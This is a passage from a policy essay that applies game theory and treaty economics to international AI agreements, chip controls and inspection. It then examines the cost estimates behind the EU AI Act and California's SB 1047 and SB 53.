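Now suppose both governments believe that the chance of disaster is 20%. Then c is 40, and every payoff falls by another 30 except the 60s in the top left. A country that accelerates alone now gets 40, less than the 60 it gets if both are careful, so neither wants to accelerate first. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate should still accelerate, because it then gets 20 instead of 0 and faces the same risk of disaster either way. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and with these numbers the dilemma becomes one when both governments believe the chance of disaster is above 10%.

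A coordination game can still end badly if the countries don't trust each other. A country should be careful if the probability that its rival will be careful is higher than the gain from accelerating alone divided by c. The countries therefore need less trust when both think the race is more dangerous. The threshold is 83% when the believed chance of disaster is 12%, 50% when it is 20%, and 20% when it is 50%.

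Other assumptions lead to neither game. If accelerating doesn't help a country win, perhaps because accidents cause a public backlash, both countries prefer to be careful whatever the other does. The same is true if coming second is better than coming first. The RAND appendix combines these two conditions, but together they cancel out. The result also changes if a second accelerating country adds to the risk, a case Abraham and colleagues leave for later work. Suppose the chance of disaster is 5% if one country accelerates and 20% if both do. A country may then want to accelerate if its rival is careful and be careful if its rival accelerates. This is the game of chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it won't back down.

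The RAND study also models a race over many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. Both countries promise to be careful, and if one cheats, both accelerate from then on. If we ignore what countries earn from AI along the way, the promise holds when the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below c divided by the gain from accelerating alone. In the first example this threshold is 10/20, or one half, so the promise can hold even in a prisoner's dilemma.

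If a round is the time it takes to notice cheating, this condition implies that faster detection makes cheating less attractive. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of arriving each year. A country is better off not cheating if its rival would notice within a year. But if the rival took three years to notice, AGI would have a 66% chance of arriving first, and the country would be better off cheating.

That is probably too optimistic, because both countries start each round level in the model, whereas a real cheater would keep what it had learned. The countries' choices also don't affect how fast AGI arrives in the model, so the model is about how carefully they work and can't show whether they would agree to a pause.

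### Why treaties ask little or bind few

As the number of countries grows, each is more tempted to leave the work to others. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found that treaties with no outside enforcer can improve little on having no treaty. They tend to have either many members who promise little or few members who promise a lot.

Suppose ten identical countries share the same air. Each unit of pollution cut is worth $1 billion to every country, and cutting n units costs a country n²/2 billion dollars. If each country acts alone, it cuts only one unit, because a second would cost it more than it gains. Each country is then $9.5 billion better off than if nobody cut anything. If all ten cut ten units each, every country would be $50 billion better off than if nobody cut anything.

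But a country that left this treaty would save nearly all its costs and still benefit from the cleaner air. Even if the other nine responded by cutting pollution a little less, the country that left would be $81.5 billion better off. A country would also gain by leaving a smaller treaty, as long as the treaty had more than three members. Leaving a treaty of three gains nothing, because the remaining two would reduce their own pollution cuts enough to cancel the saving. With a hundred countries, the largest stable treaty would still have three members.

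A treaty can instead ask less of every country. If all ten countries cut two units, each is $18 billion better off, almost twice the gain with no treaty. A country that left would gain only half a billion dollars even if nobody responded, so a mild punishment would keep it in. In this example, every country also does better under the shallow treaty than under the deep treaty of three, which leaves its members $11.5 billion better off and outsiders $15.5 billion.

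Severe punishments are less credible because they usually also hurt the countries that impose them. Barrett concludes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that cooperation is often hardest when it would achieve the most, since only a severe punishment could then prevent free-riding. Two countries can often prevent it by threatening to end their cooperation. When there are three or more, the injured countries may prefer to renegotiate with a cheater, and the threat is weaker because everyone knows this in advance.

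Whether countries can cooperate fully depends on the problem as well as on how many countries are involved. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) finds that three countries are too many for full cooperation on some problems, while 200 are few enough on others. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds that loose, broad and short-lived agreements can leave every country better off than tight, narrow ones, and that an agreement can start with few members and gain more over time.

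### Montreal, Kyoto and the climate club

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combined wide participation with deep cuts. It banned trade in these chemicals between members and outsiders. The ban made participation a coordination game, in which countries preferred to join once enough others had. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the other members secured its compliance by hinting at trade restrictions.

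Barrett explains that countries believed the threat of trade restrictions because members had their own reasons to impose them. If members stopped making the chemicals but kept trading with outsiders, factories would move abroad. The treaty also paid developing countries for the cost of complying, which made it fairer to threaten them with sanctions.

Other conditions besides the trade ban helped the agreement succeed. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that companies had reasonable substitutes for the chemicals, scientists agreed on the cause of the damage, and most countries expected to gain more than they paid. Some influential countries had reason to act even if no others did.

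The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set emission targets for industrialised countries but had no comparable penalty for staying out. Barrett argues that the negotiators should have worked out what they could enforce before bargaining over targets. The United States never ratified the treaty, and Canada later withdrew.

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposes penalizing countries that stay out of a climate agreement. Members would keep their carbon price above an agreed minimum and charge a tariff on all imports from non-members. Unlike many sanctions, a small tariff can benefit the country that imposes it, which makes the threat more believable.

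Nordhaus simulated the club with 15 regions and 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. Without a tariff, no region joined. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a 3% tariff was enough to achieve all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50, a 5% tariff achieved nearly all of them. At $100, the club achieved very little except at the highest tariffs, because most countries preferred paying the tariff to making such deep cuts in emissions.

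In one example, all other rich countries have joined a $25 club and the United States is deciding whether to follow. Joining would make it $8.2 billion a year worse off if there were no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off with a 4% tariff.

These results assume that outsiders don't retaliate with tariffs, which is a strong assumption for China or the United States. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) shows that linking trade to a public good creates at best a coordination game, so every country could still end up staying out of the agreement.

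### What carries over to AI

An AI agreement would need far fewer members than a climate treaty, because nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese. With two main parties, a threat to end cooperation is more believable than with ten.

Free-riding may also be less attractive under an AI treaty than under a pollution treaty. A country that leaves a pollution treaty still benefits from the other members' cuts. If one careless country can cause a disaster for everyone, a country that leaves an AI treaty destroys much of the safety it hoped to enjoy for free. But this also means that a strict treaty among a few countries does little good if a capable country stays outside it. Britain, France and Canada could promise each other perfect caution without making anyone much safer from an American or Chinese accident.

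An AI treaty could also deny non-members something they need, as the Montreal Protocol did. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A few governments could therefore cut off the supply of these chips to a country that refused to join.

Two other differences make agreement harder. Governments may value being first to develop advanced AI far more than any saving on pollution control, and by Barrett's reasoning only very severe punishments could then deter cheating. A country can also make progress through better software, which satellites can't detect.

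### What inspectors can learn from chips

Past arms control agreements suggest that inspection matters a great deal. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after joining. American and Soviet limits on nuclear missiles worked better, partly because each side could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite. Large data centres are similarly hard to hide. A site with 100,000 AI chips uses roughly 140 megawatts, enough to power more than 100,000 American homes.

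Counting a country's chips shows how much it could do with them, but not what it is doing. The same data centre can train a new model, serve customers or run thousands of AI agents that do research. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed checking this by having chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training, while the developer keeps a full account of the training. Inspectors would then repeat small parts of the training to see whether the records matched the account. They would also have to track where the chips went, because an unregistered chip would leave them no record to check.

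Efficiency gains weaken any limit that counts only computing power. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 12,500 in two years and 4,400 in three:

| Years from now | Chips for the same result | Electricity |
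|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 140 MW |
| 1 | 35,000 | 50 MW |
| 2 | 12,500 | 18 MW |
| 3 | 4,400 | 6 MW |

A 6-megawatt site looks like any other small data centre. The estimate covers the years up to 2023, and AI now speeds up this kind of research, so progress may be faster today. Inspectors could respond by lowering the limit each year, but they would then have to inspect universities and ordinary companies too.

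How much a hidden training site matters depends on what the agreement is for. If the danger comes from any model above a certain level, such as one that can design a pathogen, a hidden site will eventually be able to train it. If countries mainly fear falling behind, a hidden site with 4,400 chips is no great threat while the declared sites use 100,000 chips and the same improved software. This is a reason to prefer a slower pace to a complete halt, during which a small secret project could overtake the declared sites.

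In the coordination game with a 20% chance of disaster, inspection only has to make each country more than 50% sure that the other is keeping its promise. A government that thinks the chance of disaster is 12% would need much better evidence.

### Chips as leverage

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, announced a rule in November to stop them from getting around the restrictions this way.

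The US interim final rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users. The stated reason is the risk that chips will end up elsewhere.

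US chip controls may slow China down, but they don't by themselves give it a reason to join an agreement. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban gave countries a reason to join because it ended for any country that did. The chip controls apply regardless of how safely Chinese developers work, so China can't get them relaxed by being more careful. To use them as leverage, the United States would have to offer to relax them in return for something inspectors could check.

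In the first RAND example, a country that breaks a careful arrangement gets 70 instead of 60. If it also received computing power worth more than 10, which it would lose by cheating, it would do better to keep its promise.

Rented computing power would suit such a deal better than exported chips. If China broke the agreement, it would keep any chips it had bought, but the owner of a data centre in Malaysia could cut off a Chinese customer the same day. The November rule restricts rented access, even though it is the easiest kind to withdraw. But the rule requires a licence rather than banning this access, so a future administration could still grant licences as part of a deal.

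China would also have to believe that the United States would keep its side of the agreement. American officials see the controls as good for national security whatever China does. That makes their threat to keep the controls credible, but it gives China less reason to believe a promise to lift them.

Export controls also encourage China to make its own chips. If an Nvidia chip does twice the work of a Huawei chip at the same price, a Chinese company that can buy either will choose Nvidia. If it can't buy Nvidia chips, it will buy Huawei's and help fund Huawei's next design. The more chips China makes, the less it will give up to get American ones, and better software has the same effect. If the United States wants to trade access to its chips for an agreement, it will probably get more by doing so soon.

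### Harm abroad and shares in the gains

Governments may require too little caution even when nobody is racing. Nordhaus estimates that each ton of carbon dioxide emitted by the US does $25 of damage, $21 of it in other countries. Suppose an AI accident would do $30 billion of expected harm, split the same way, and a $10 billion precaution would prevent it. The precaution is worthwhile for the world, but it would save Americans only $4.8 billion, so a US government that counted only its own citizens would not require it. This matters less for a risk of human extinction, because by Jones's figures the danger to a country's own people can be enough to justify a lot of spending.

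Foreign victims could make up the difference by suing, but they face more obstacles than domestic ones. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. The case never went ahead, but it raised questions about which country's courts should hear it and which law they should apply. In another of Tran's examples, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. A patient who gets bad advice can sue the local company, but it is unclear whether the American developer owes the patient anything.

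A modest treaty could let foreign victims sue in a developer's home country on the same terms as its citizens. Countries could also set up a shared compensation fund, as they have for some nuclear accidents. But developers' home countries would bear most of the cost, so other countries would need to offer something in return, such as access to their markets.

Sharing the gains from AI can weaken the incentive to race. In the first RAND example, suppose the countries agree that the winner will give the loser 25. The winner then gets 75 and the loser 45, and the gain from accelerating alone falls from 20 to 7.5. That is less than the expected loss from a disaster, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game, even though both countries still put the chance of disaster at only 5%.

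But a country with a decisive lead might not keep such a promise, and nobody could make it pay. Barrett found a similar problem with the Montreal Protocol, where the difficulty shifted from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay poor countries. Sharing benefits before any country has a decisive lead is more credible. For example, countries could exchange shares in their leading developers or give each other access to new models as they appear.

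Bargaining over shares can also break up a larger group. In Nordhaus's example, three countries divide a gain of 300 equally and make decisions by majority. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and a new majority can overturn any division. A fixed formula, perhaps based on population, would leave less room for such bargaining.

Countries without frontier developers may have to give something up too. Malaysia, for instance, could lose data-centre business under strict rules on who may rent chips. Payments under the Montreal Protocol are a good precedent for compensating such countries, and cheap access to AI models might be worth more to them than cash.

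### Whether any agreement is feasible

Many people think no agreement could hold. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post that argues against this view, quotes two people who hold it. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote in 2024 that "breakout" from an agreement would be too easy. He argued that a country a few months behind might never catch up, so each side would be tempted to race ahead and would fear that the other was about to. He added that climate treaties have done badly on what looks like a much easier problem.

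The other, Hunter Ash, argues that nuclear weapons are a poor comparison. A country can build them without using them, and its rival holds back for fear of retaliation. If building a superintelligent AI is the same as using it, a country that has kept its promise not to build one has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that an agreement could work only if the chance of disaster were well above 50%.

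The post's reply is that this number depends on how bad the disaster would be. Suppose winning is worth W, losing costs W, and a disaster, which has probability q if anyone builds the AI, costs D. If neither country builds it, both get zero. A country that builds it alone expects (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when

q > W/(W + D).

If a disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, as Ash says. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both given estimates at least that high. A country's fear of losing doesn't affect the threshold, because a country that builds alone can't lose the race.

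A commenter on the post objected that a leader might value winning much more than this suggests, because superintelligent AI could save that leader from ageing and death. That would raise the threshold. The author replied that few people in government think about AI this way, although the heads of AI companies may.

The formula is correct, but it shows only that an agreement could hold once both sides trusted it. Each country is still better off building the AI if it expects its rival to build it. Both governments also have to believe in the danger. In the RAND example, suppose one government puts the chance of disaster at 2% and the other at 20%. The first accelerates whatever its rival does, and the second, knowing this, accelerates too. The less worried government decides the outcome, so evidence that convinced it of the danger would do more good than further alarming the other. *Equilibrium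 Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND study, also concludes that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) makes a broader case for pessimism. Dasdan scores problems by how hard they are to solve by agreement, and ranks the governance of transformative AI as the hardest, above climate change and nuclear weapons. The paper also compares AI with past successes in arms control on eight points, and judges AI less favourable on most of them. But the scoring is rough, and the argument holds only if each side gains by racing whatever the other does. Dasdan states this condition, but it fails if both governments think the risk is high enough. The main illustration, the rapid build-up of drones by Russia and Ukraine, is a weak parallel because the two countries were already at war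 and neither expected its own drones to turn on it.

Aschenbrenner's comparison with climate treaties can support either side of the argument. Those treaties needed many more countries, and most of them had no penalty for outsiders. His point about breakout is stronger, because it depends on how quickly a hidden lead becomes decisive, which neither the RAND model nor the blog post estimates. Inspectors who need six months to find a secret project are of little use if a lead becomes decisive within weeks, but even slow inspections could deter cheating if it takes years.

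Shallow agreements are possible. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government wanted to hand that decision to a machine, so the statement needed no inspectors and probably changed little. A promise to warn each other when an AI agent escapes and crosses a border would require slightly more. Each country would have to admit its own embarrassing failures, but would also be warned about the other's.

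## Cost estimates and expert advice in European and Californian AI law

Few of the rules discussed so far have become law. The European Union passed a law on advanced AI after an official estimate of costs, and California passed one after a report by scientists and a lawyer.

### How the Commission priced the AI Act

The European Commission drafts EU laws. In 2002 it introduced impact assessments, which are official estimates of a proposed law's costs and benefits. It now requires one for every major proposal and publishes the two together, as *Impact assessment in EU lawmaking* explains. The Commission's *Guidelines on Impact Assessment* say that the assessments aid political decisions but do not replace them.

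The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021) compared five options:

| Option | Compliance cost in 2025 | Cost of checking compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary label | €0–3 billion | None |
| 2. Separate rules for particular uses | No estimate | No estimate |
| 3. Binding rules for high-risk systems | €100–500 million | About €100 million |
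| 3+. Option 3 and voluntary codes for other systems | €100–500 million, plus any voluntary costs | Slightly over €100 million |
| 4. Binding rules for all AI | About €3 billion | €1–3 billion |

The Commission chose option 3+. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, marks exams or works as a safety component in a machine.

The costs came from a study that the Commission had ordered. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, took a typical system that costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks the law would add and estimated the minutes each would take, using standard German government tables. The tasks came to 343 hours, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. Bought-in data, security tests and a fifth of an employee's time added €18,300. The total was €29,277 a year, or 17% of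 the development cost:

| Requirement | Cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |

The Commission's own figure was €6,000–7,000. The Commission left out robustness and accuracy because companies have to make sure their products work anyway, and human oversight because the user pays for it. That left €10,780, from which it deducted about a third for other things companies already do. It called the result 4–5% of the €170,000 development cost, although the correct share is 3.5–4.1%. It then multiplied its 4–5% by a forecast of €65 billion for European AI investment in 2025 and assumed that 5–15% of AI systems would be high-risk.

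Human oversight is a cost to society whoever pays for it. If 5–15% of systems needed oversight at the cost the study estimates, users would pay roughly another €150–450 million a year, about as much as developers would.

The assumed wage of €32 an hour was also doubtful. When Renda and colleagues showed their estimates to experts at a workshop, most said it was too low for AI specialists. Doubling the wage would raise the study's total to about €40,000 per system, or 24% of the development cost.

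For small companies, the largest omission was the quality management system, a set of documented procedures that the law requires from providers of high-risk AI. The study estimated that a new one would cost €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. According to WIRED's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said that including this cost would be "misleading" because most AI companies already had such systems. Medical device makers may already have them, but a new software company is less likely to. By the Commission's figures, the average small or medium-sized enterprise adds €174,000 of value a year, so the set-up cost alone could exceed that.

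The Commission's internal reviewer, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021), was also dissatisfied. It rejected the first draft in December 2020, partly because the draft didn't show how large the costs would be for the systems the law would regulate. The Board approved the second draft but complained that it still didn't justify its cost estimates or give their sources. It asked the Commission to explain where and why the draft's figures differed from the study's.

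### The benefits without a price

The draft assessment listed lower risks to safety and fundamental rights as "Not quantifiable", and higher trust in AI as "Not directly quantifiable". The Commission compared the options by giving each one zero to three plus signs for how well it would meet each objective.

A footnote in the final version cited an estimate by European Parliament researchers that common EU rules on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP by 2030, compared with separate national rules. The Commission didn't count this as a benefit of any option, which was sensible because the estimate covered a different set of rules.

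The Commission did address the trade-off between rights and money in one hypothetical case, where recruitment software would be profitable only if its maker didn't have to stop it from discriminating against women. The Commission concluded that the right to equal treatment should prevail over the lost business. This is a defensible legal judgement, but it requires no economic estimate and doesn't help decide how much testing is enough.

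### The €31 billion dispute

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published a far higher estimate. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller 2021) put the cost at €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. The think tank's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* (Mueller), added that a small or medium-sized company using a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000.

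Renda's team replied in September. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), named after the Brussels think tank that led the study, said that Mueller had apparently taken the study's upper estimate for all AI systems. The study's yearly figures for 2021 to 2025 show how much each assumption matters:

| Assumption | Cost in the EU, 2021–25 |
|---|---|
| The rules cover all AI, and companies do nothing already | €31.3 billion |
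| The rules cover all AI, and companies do some of the work already | €24.2 billion |
| The rules cover 10% of AI, and companies do nothing already | €3.1 billion |
| The rules cover 10% of AI, and companies do some of the work already | €2.4 billion |

The first row is almost exactly Mueller's total. Changing the share of AI that the rules cover changes the total tenfold, while allowing for existing work lowers it by less than a quarter. CEPS was right that the main requirements never applied to all AI. Mueller had also argued that about 35% of the economy, by value, was in high-risk sectors, but the law covers only particular uses within a sector. In education, for example, it covers software that grades students but not software that plans the timetable. Even if the rules had covered 35% of AI, the total would have been €11 billion.

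Mueller told WIRED that his figure included a quality management system, and that the debate depended on what fraction of AI would count as high-risk. The quality management system explains the €400,000 for a small company, but the €31 billion can be reached without it. He was right about the fraction, which the study had assumed to be 10%. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, also challenged that assumption in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (Voss, 2022), and asked for a substitute assessment by Parliament's own staff.

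Better evidence came in 2023, when the German institute appliedAI assessed 106 AI systems that companies used. It found that 18% were high-risk, 42% were not, and 40% were unclear. At 18%, the earlier study's €2.4 billion estimate rises to €4.4 billion, and if all the unclear cases were also high-risk, it rises to €14 billion. The companies in the sample may not have been typical, but the unclear cases suggest that better legal drafting could have reduced the uncertainty more than better economic analysis.

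Both sides also had the dates wrong. The study assumed the law would take effect in 2022, but the EU didn't adopt it until 2024, and the high-risk rules weren't due to apply until August 2026. So apart from early preparation, companies spent almost nothing to comply with those rules in the five years the totals covered.

### What lawmakers did with the analysis

After the rebuttal, The Parliament Magazine still used the €31 billion figure in the headline of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article that cites a 2025 study. In *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson criticised both the Commission's analysis and Mueller's, and asked the Commission to explain several points further.

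The final Act differs from the version the Commission had assessed. In 2021 the Commission considered and discarded a ban on predictive policing and a separate duty to assess effects on fundamental rights. The final Act bans predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime, and it requires public bodies and some companies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. It also exempts some systems on the high-risk list if they pose no significant risk. These changes affect both the cost per system and the number of systems covered, so the estimate of €100–500 million does not apply to the law that passed.

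### Rules for general-purpose models

The largest addition was rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The 2021 assessment noted that most AI systems still followed rules written by programmers. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, while the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, were still working on the law.

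The three institutions promised in 2016 to make EU legislation as efficient and simple as possible, according to the European Parliament's *Interinstitutional agreement on better law-making*. The Parliament and the Council also agreed to assess their own substantial amendments, but only when they consider it appropriate and necessary. They appear to have published no assessment of the rules on general-purpose AI comparable to the Commission's.

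Those rules presume that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Its developer must then test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Engineers can roughly estimate the number of calculations before training starts by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 calculations, above the threshold.

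Negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023. The Commission explained that the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. It therefore reflected the frontier in 2023, not an estimate of the level at which models become dangerous. A few weeks earlier, President Biden had set a threshold ten times as high for reporting to the American government.

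Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI policy, argued in 2024 that training computation is a good first filter because officials can measure it early and it tends to rise with a model's abilities. They warned against using it alone to decide what a developer must do. The computer scientist Sara Hooker was more critical, arguing that the link between computation and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. If the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, a model that took 10^25 calculations to train in 2023 would take an eighth of that two years later and escape the presumption. The Act partly allows for this by letting the Commission change the threshold, or designate a smaller model because of its abilities or number of users.

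An economist could have compared several thresholds. Suppose that complying costs €5 million a year per model, and that lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 floating-point operations would cover 20 more models. The extra €100 million a year would be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly chance of a €1 trillion catastrophe by at least 0.01 percentage points. Engineers would have had to judge whether any of the 20 models could contribute to such a catastrophe, a more useful question than whether 10^25 is a suitable number.

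The details went into a code of practice, published in July 2025. The Commission appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to draft it, most of them computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers. They included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the copyright lawyer Alexander Peukert. Nearly 1,000 companies, researchers and other groups could comment on the drafts. Developers who sign the code promise to decide in advance how much risk they will accept and, in most cases, to let outside evaluators test their riskiest models.

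The code's drafters couldn't add duties to those in the Act. They could only suggest ways to fulfil them, and developers may choose others. So legal limits and technical judgement shaped the code far more than any estimate of its costs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### The savings from simplification

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU rules on data, privacy and AI, which it claimed would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. One change to the AI Act would extend the lighter paperwork for small and medium-sized companies to companies with up to 750 employees. The Commission said this would save at least €225 million a year.

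That figure is hard to reconcile with the 2021 assessment. If the high-risk rules cost companies of all sizes a total of €100–500 million a year, simpler paperwork for one group of mid-sized companies could hardly save €225 million. Either the Commission greatly underestimated the original cost, the market grew much faster than it expected, or the savings estimate is too high.

The package would also postpone the high-risk rules, mainly because the technical standards that companies need weren't ready. For most uses, the delay would be 16 months, until December 2027. Based on the Commission's 2021 cost estimates, this would save €130–670 million. But job applicants and patients would go without the law's intended protection during the delay. The Commission hadn't estimated the monetary value of that protection in 2021, so it had no figure to subtract from the savings.

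The Commission published a shorter staff document with the package instead of a full impact assessment, arguing that the changes were targeted. It had gone further with three other proposals, on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farm policy, skipping impact assessments because it considered them urgent. The European Ombudsman (2026) investigated those three and found maladministration because the Commission hadn't properly explained or documented why it bypassed the normal steps, as The Brussels Times reported in *Ombudsman accuses EU Commission of cutting corners in urgent law-making*. Her inquiry didn't cover the digital package.

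In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on the AI part of the package. They fixed the new dates at December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The changes to privacy and data law were moving more slowly.

### California's veto and its expert report

California's SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The state's attorney general could have sued them for serious harm.

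Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it ignored whether anyone used a model in a risky setting, and that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He argued that covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security". He did not estimate what the bill would cost.

California's legislature had no such estimate either. Its committees calculate what a bill will cost the state government but don't have to weigh the full costs and benefits for everyone else. State agencies, by contrast, must publish an economic assessment of any regulation with an impact above $50 million. When California's privacy agency proposed rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits, its assessment put the cost to businesses at about $3.5 billion in the first year. The agency narrowed the rules after companies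 and Newsom objected.

After the veto, Newsom asked three experts, none of them an economist, to lead a report on frontier AI. They were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a mathematician and computer scientist at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar and former justice of the California Supreme Court who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

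The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, relied on economic ideas. Its main argument was that developers know far more about their models' risks than customers or officials do. If developers have to disclose their safety practices, customers can reward the careful ones and governments can learn what else is necessary. As a comparison, the report cited tobacco companies, which kept evidence of harm from the public for decades. It also used the early internet to argue that early design choices can be hard to reverse, which is a reason to act before all the evidence is in.

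The report didn't put a price on its recommendations or on the harm they would prevent. Newsom signed SB 53 three months later, and the law followed much of the advice:

| Recommendation | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Disclose safety practices | Makes large developers publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Report dangerous incidents | Gives developers 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
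| Protect whistleblowers | Protects employees whose work involves serious safety risks |
| Encourage outside evaluation, with legal protection for researchers | Requires no audits and gives outside researchers no such protection, but makes developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Combine computing thresholds with other measures | Covers models above 10^26 calculations, with heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue |

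The measures that became law are cheap. The main measures left out, audits and protection for outside researchers, would have let outsiders check what developers disclose. An earlier version of SB 53 required yearly audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

A rough estimate would have been easy to make. Suppose ten developers each spend $5 million a year complying with SB 53, or $50 million in total. The law would cover that cost if it prevented one accident every 20 years that did $1 billion of damage, its threshold for a catastrophe. This calculation supports SB 53, and legislators could also have used it to judge whether audits were worth adding.

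### Cost-benefit analysis and rare catastrophes

Critics of cost-benefit analysis argue that it favours costs that are easy to count. The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling made this case against American environmental policy in their 2004 book *Priceless*. They argued that a company can say what a filter costs, but the value of a life or an undamaged forest depends on contested methods, so analysts often leave it out or set it too low. The AI Act's assessment shows the same imbalance, since it puts the cost of documentation at €4,390 per system but gives no figure for discrimination that the documents might help to prevent.

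Defenders such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reply that governments can't avoid the trade-off by refusing to estimate it. The Commission judged the rules for high-risk systems to be worth the €200–600 million a year they would cost, including checks. It also rejected option 4 as disproportionate, so it must have believed that the benefits of covering all other AI would be worth less than the several billion euros it would cost. These are judgements about the value of safety and rights, and they would have been easier to debate if the Commission had stated them.

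American agencies often compromise by using break-even analysis. They calculate how large an unpriced benefit must be to justify the cost, then ask whether that is plausible. For example, if recruitment software screens 1,000 applicants and costs €6,500 to bring into line with the AI Act, the rules break even if they save just one applicant from unfairly losing €6,500 in wages. Regulators can see that this is a low bar without putting a price on equality.

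The expected loss from catastrophes is harder to estimate because it can depend on the very worst cases. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, showed this for climate change in 2009. Suppose there is a 10% chance of damage above €1 billion, a 1% chance of damage above €10 billion, a 0.1% chance of damage above €100 billion, and so on. Each tenfold range of damage then adds about €230 million to the expected loss. An analyst who ignores damage above €100 billion gets an expected loss of €460 million, while one who counts damage up to €10 trillion gets €920 million. A €600 million rule that removed the whole risk would cost more than it saves under the first estimate, but less under the second.

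Weitzman's result means that an average can hide the most important assumption, though numbers can still be useful. An assessment of AI catastrophes should state the largest loss it counts and show how the answer changes when that loss is left out. The 2021 assessment did neither, since it was mostly about ordinary products and services.

### Choosing a forecast

Every assessment also needs a forecast of how AI will develop. Renda and colleagues used two market forecasts, neither of which covered what AI would be able to do. The forecasts put European AI investment in 2025 at €32 billion and €66 billion, and using the lower figure would have cut the €31 billion in the dispute to less than €14 billion.

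Forecasts of the economic effects differ far more. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu, who later signed the July 2026 statement, estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, argued in 2023 that AI able to replace most human labour could plausibly make the economy grow by about 30% a year, which would increase output almost fourteenfold in ten years. They said that high confidence in such growth wasn't warranted.

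The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a large panel of experts, reported in November 2025 no systematic difference between the AI forecasts of economists and computer scientists. A 2026 study by the institute suggested that experts disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Economists should be able to help estimate those effects, but they have never observed an economy with AI that capable.

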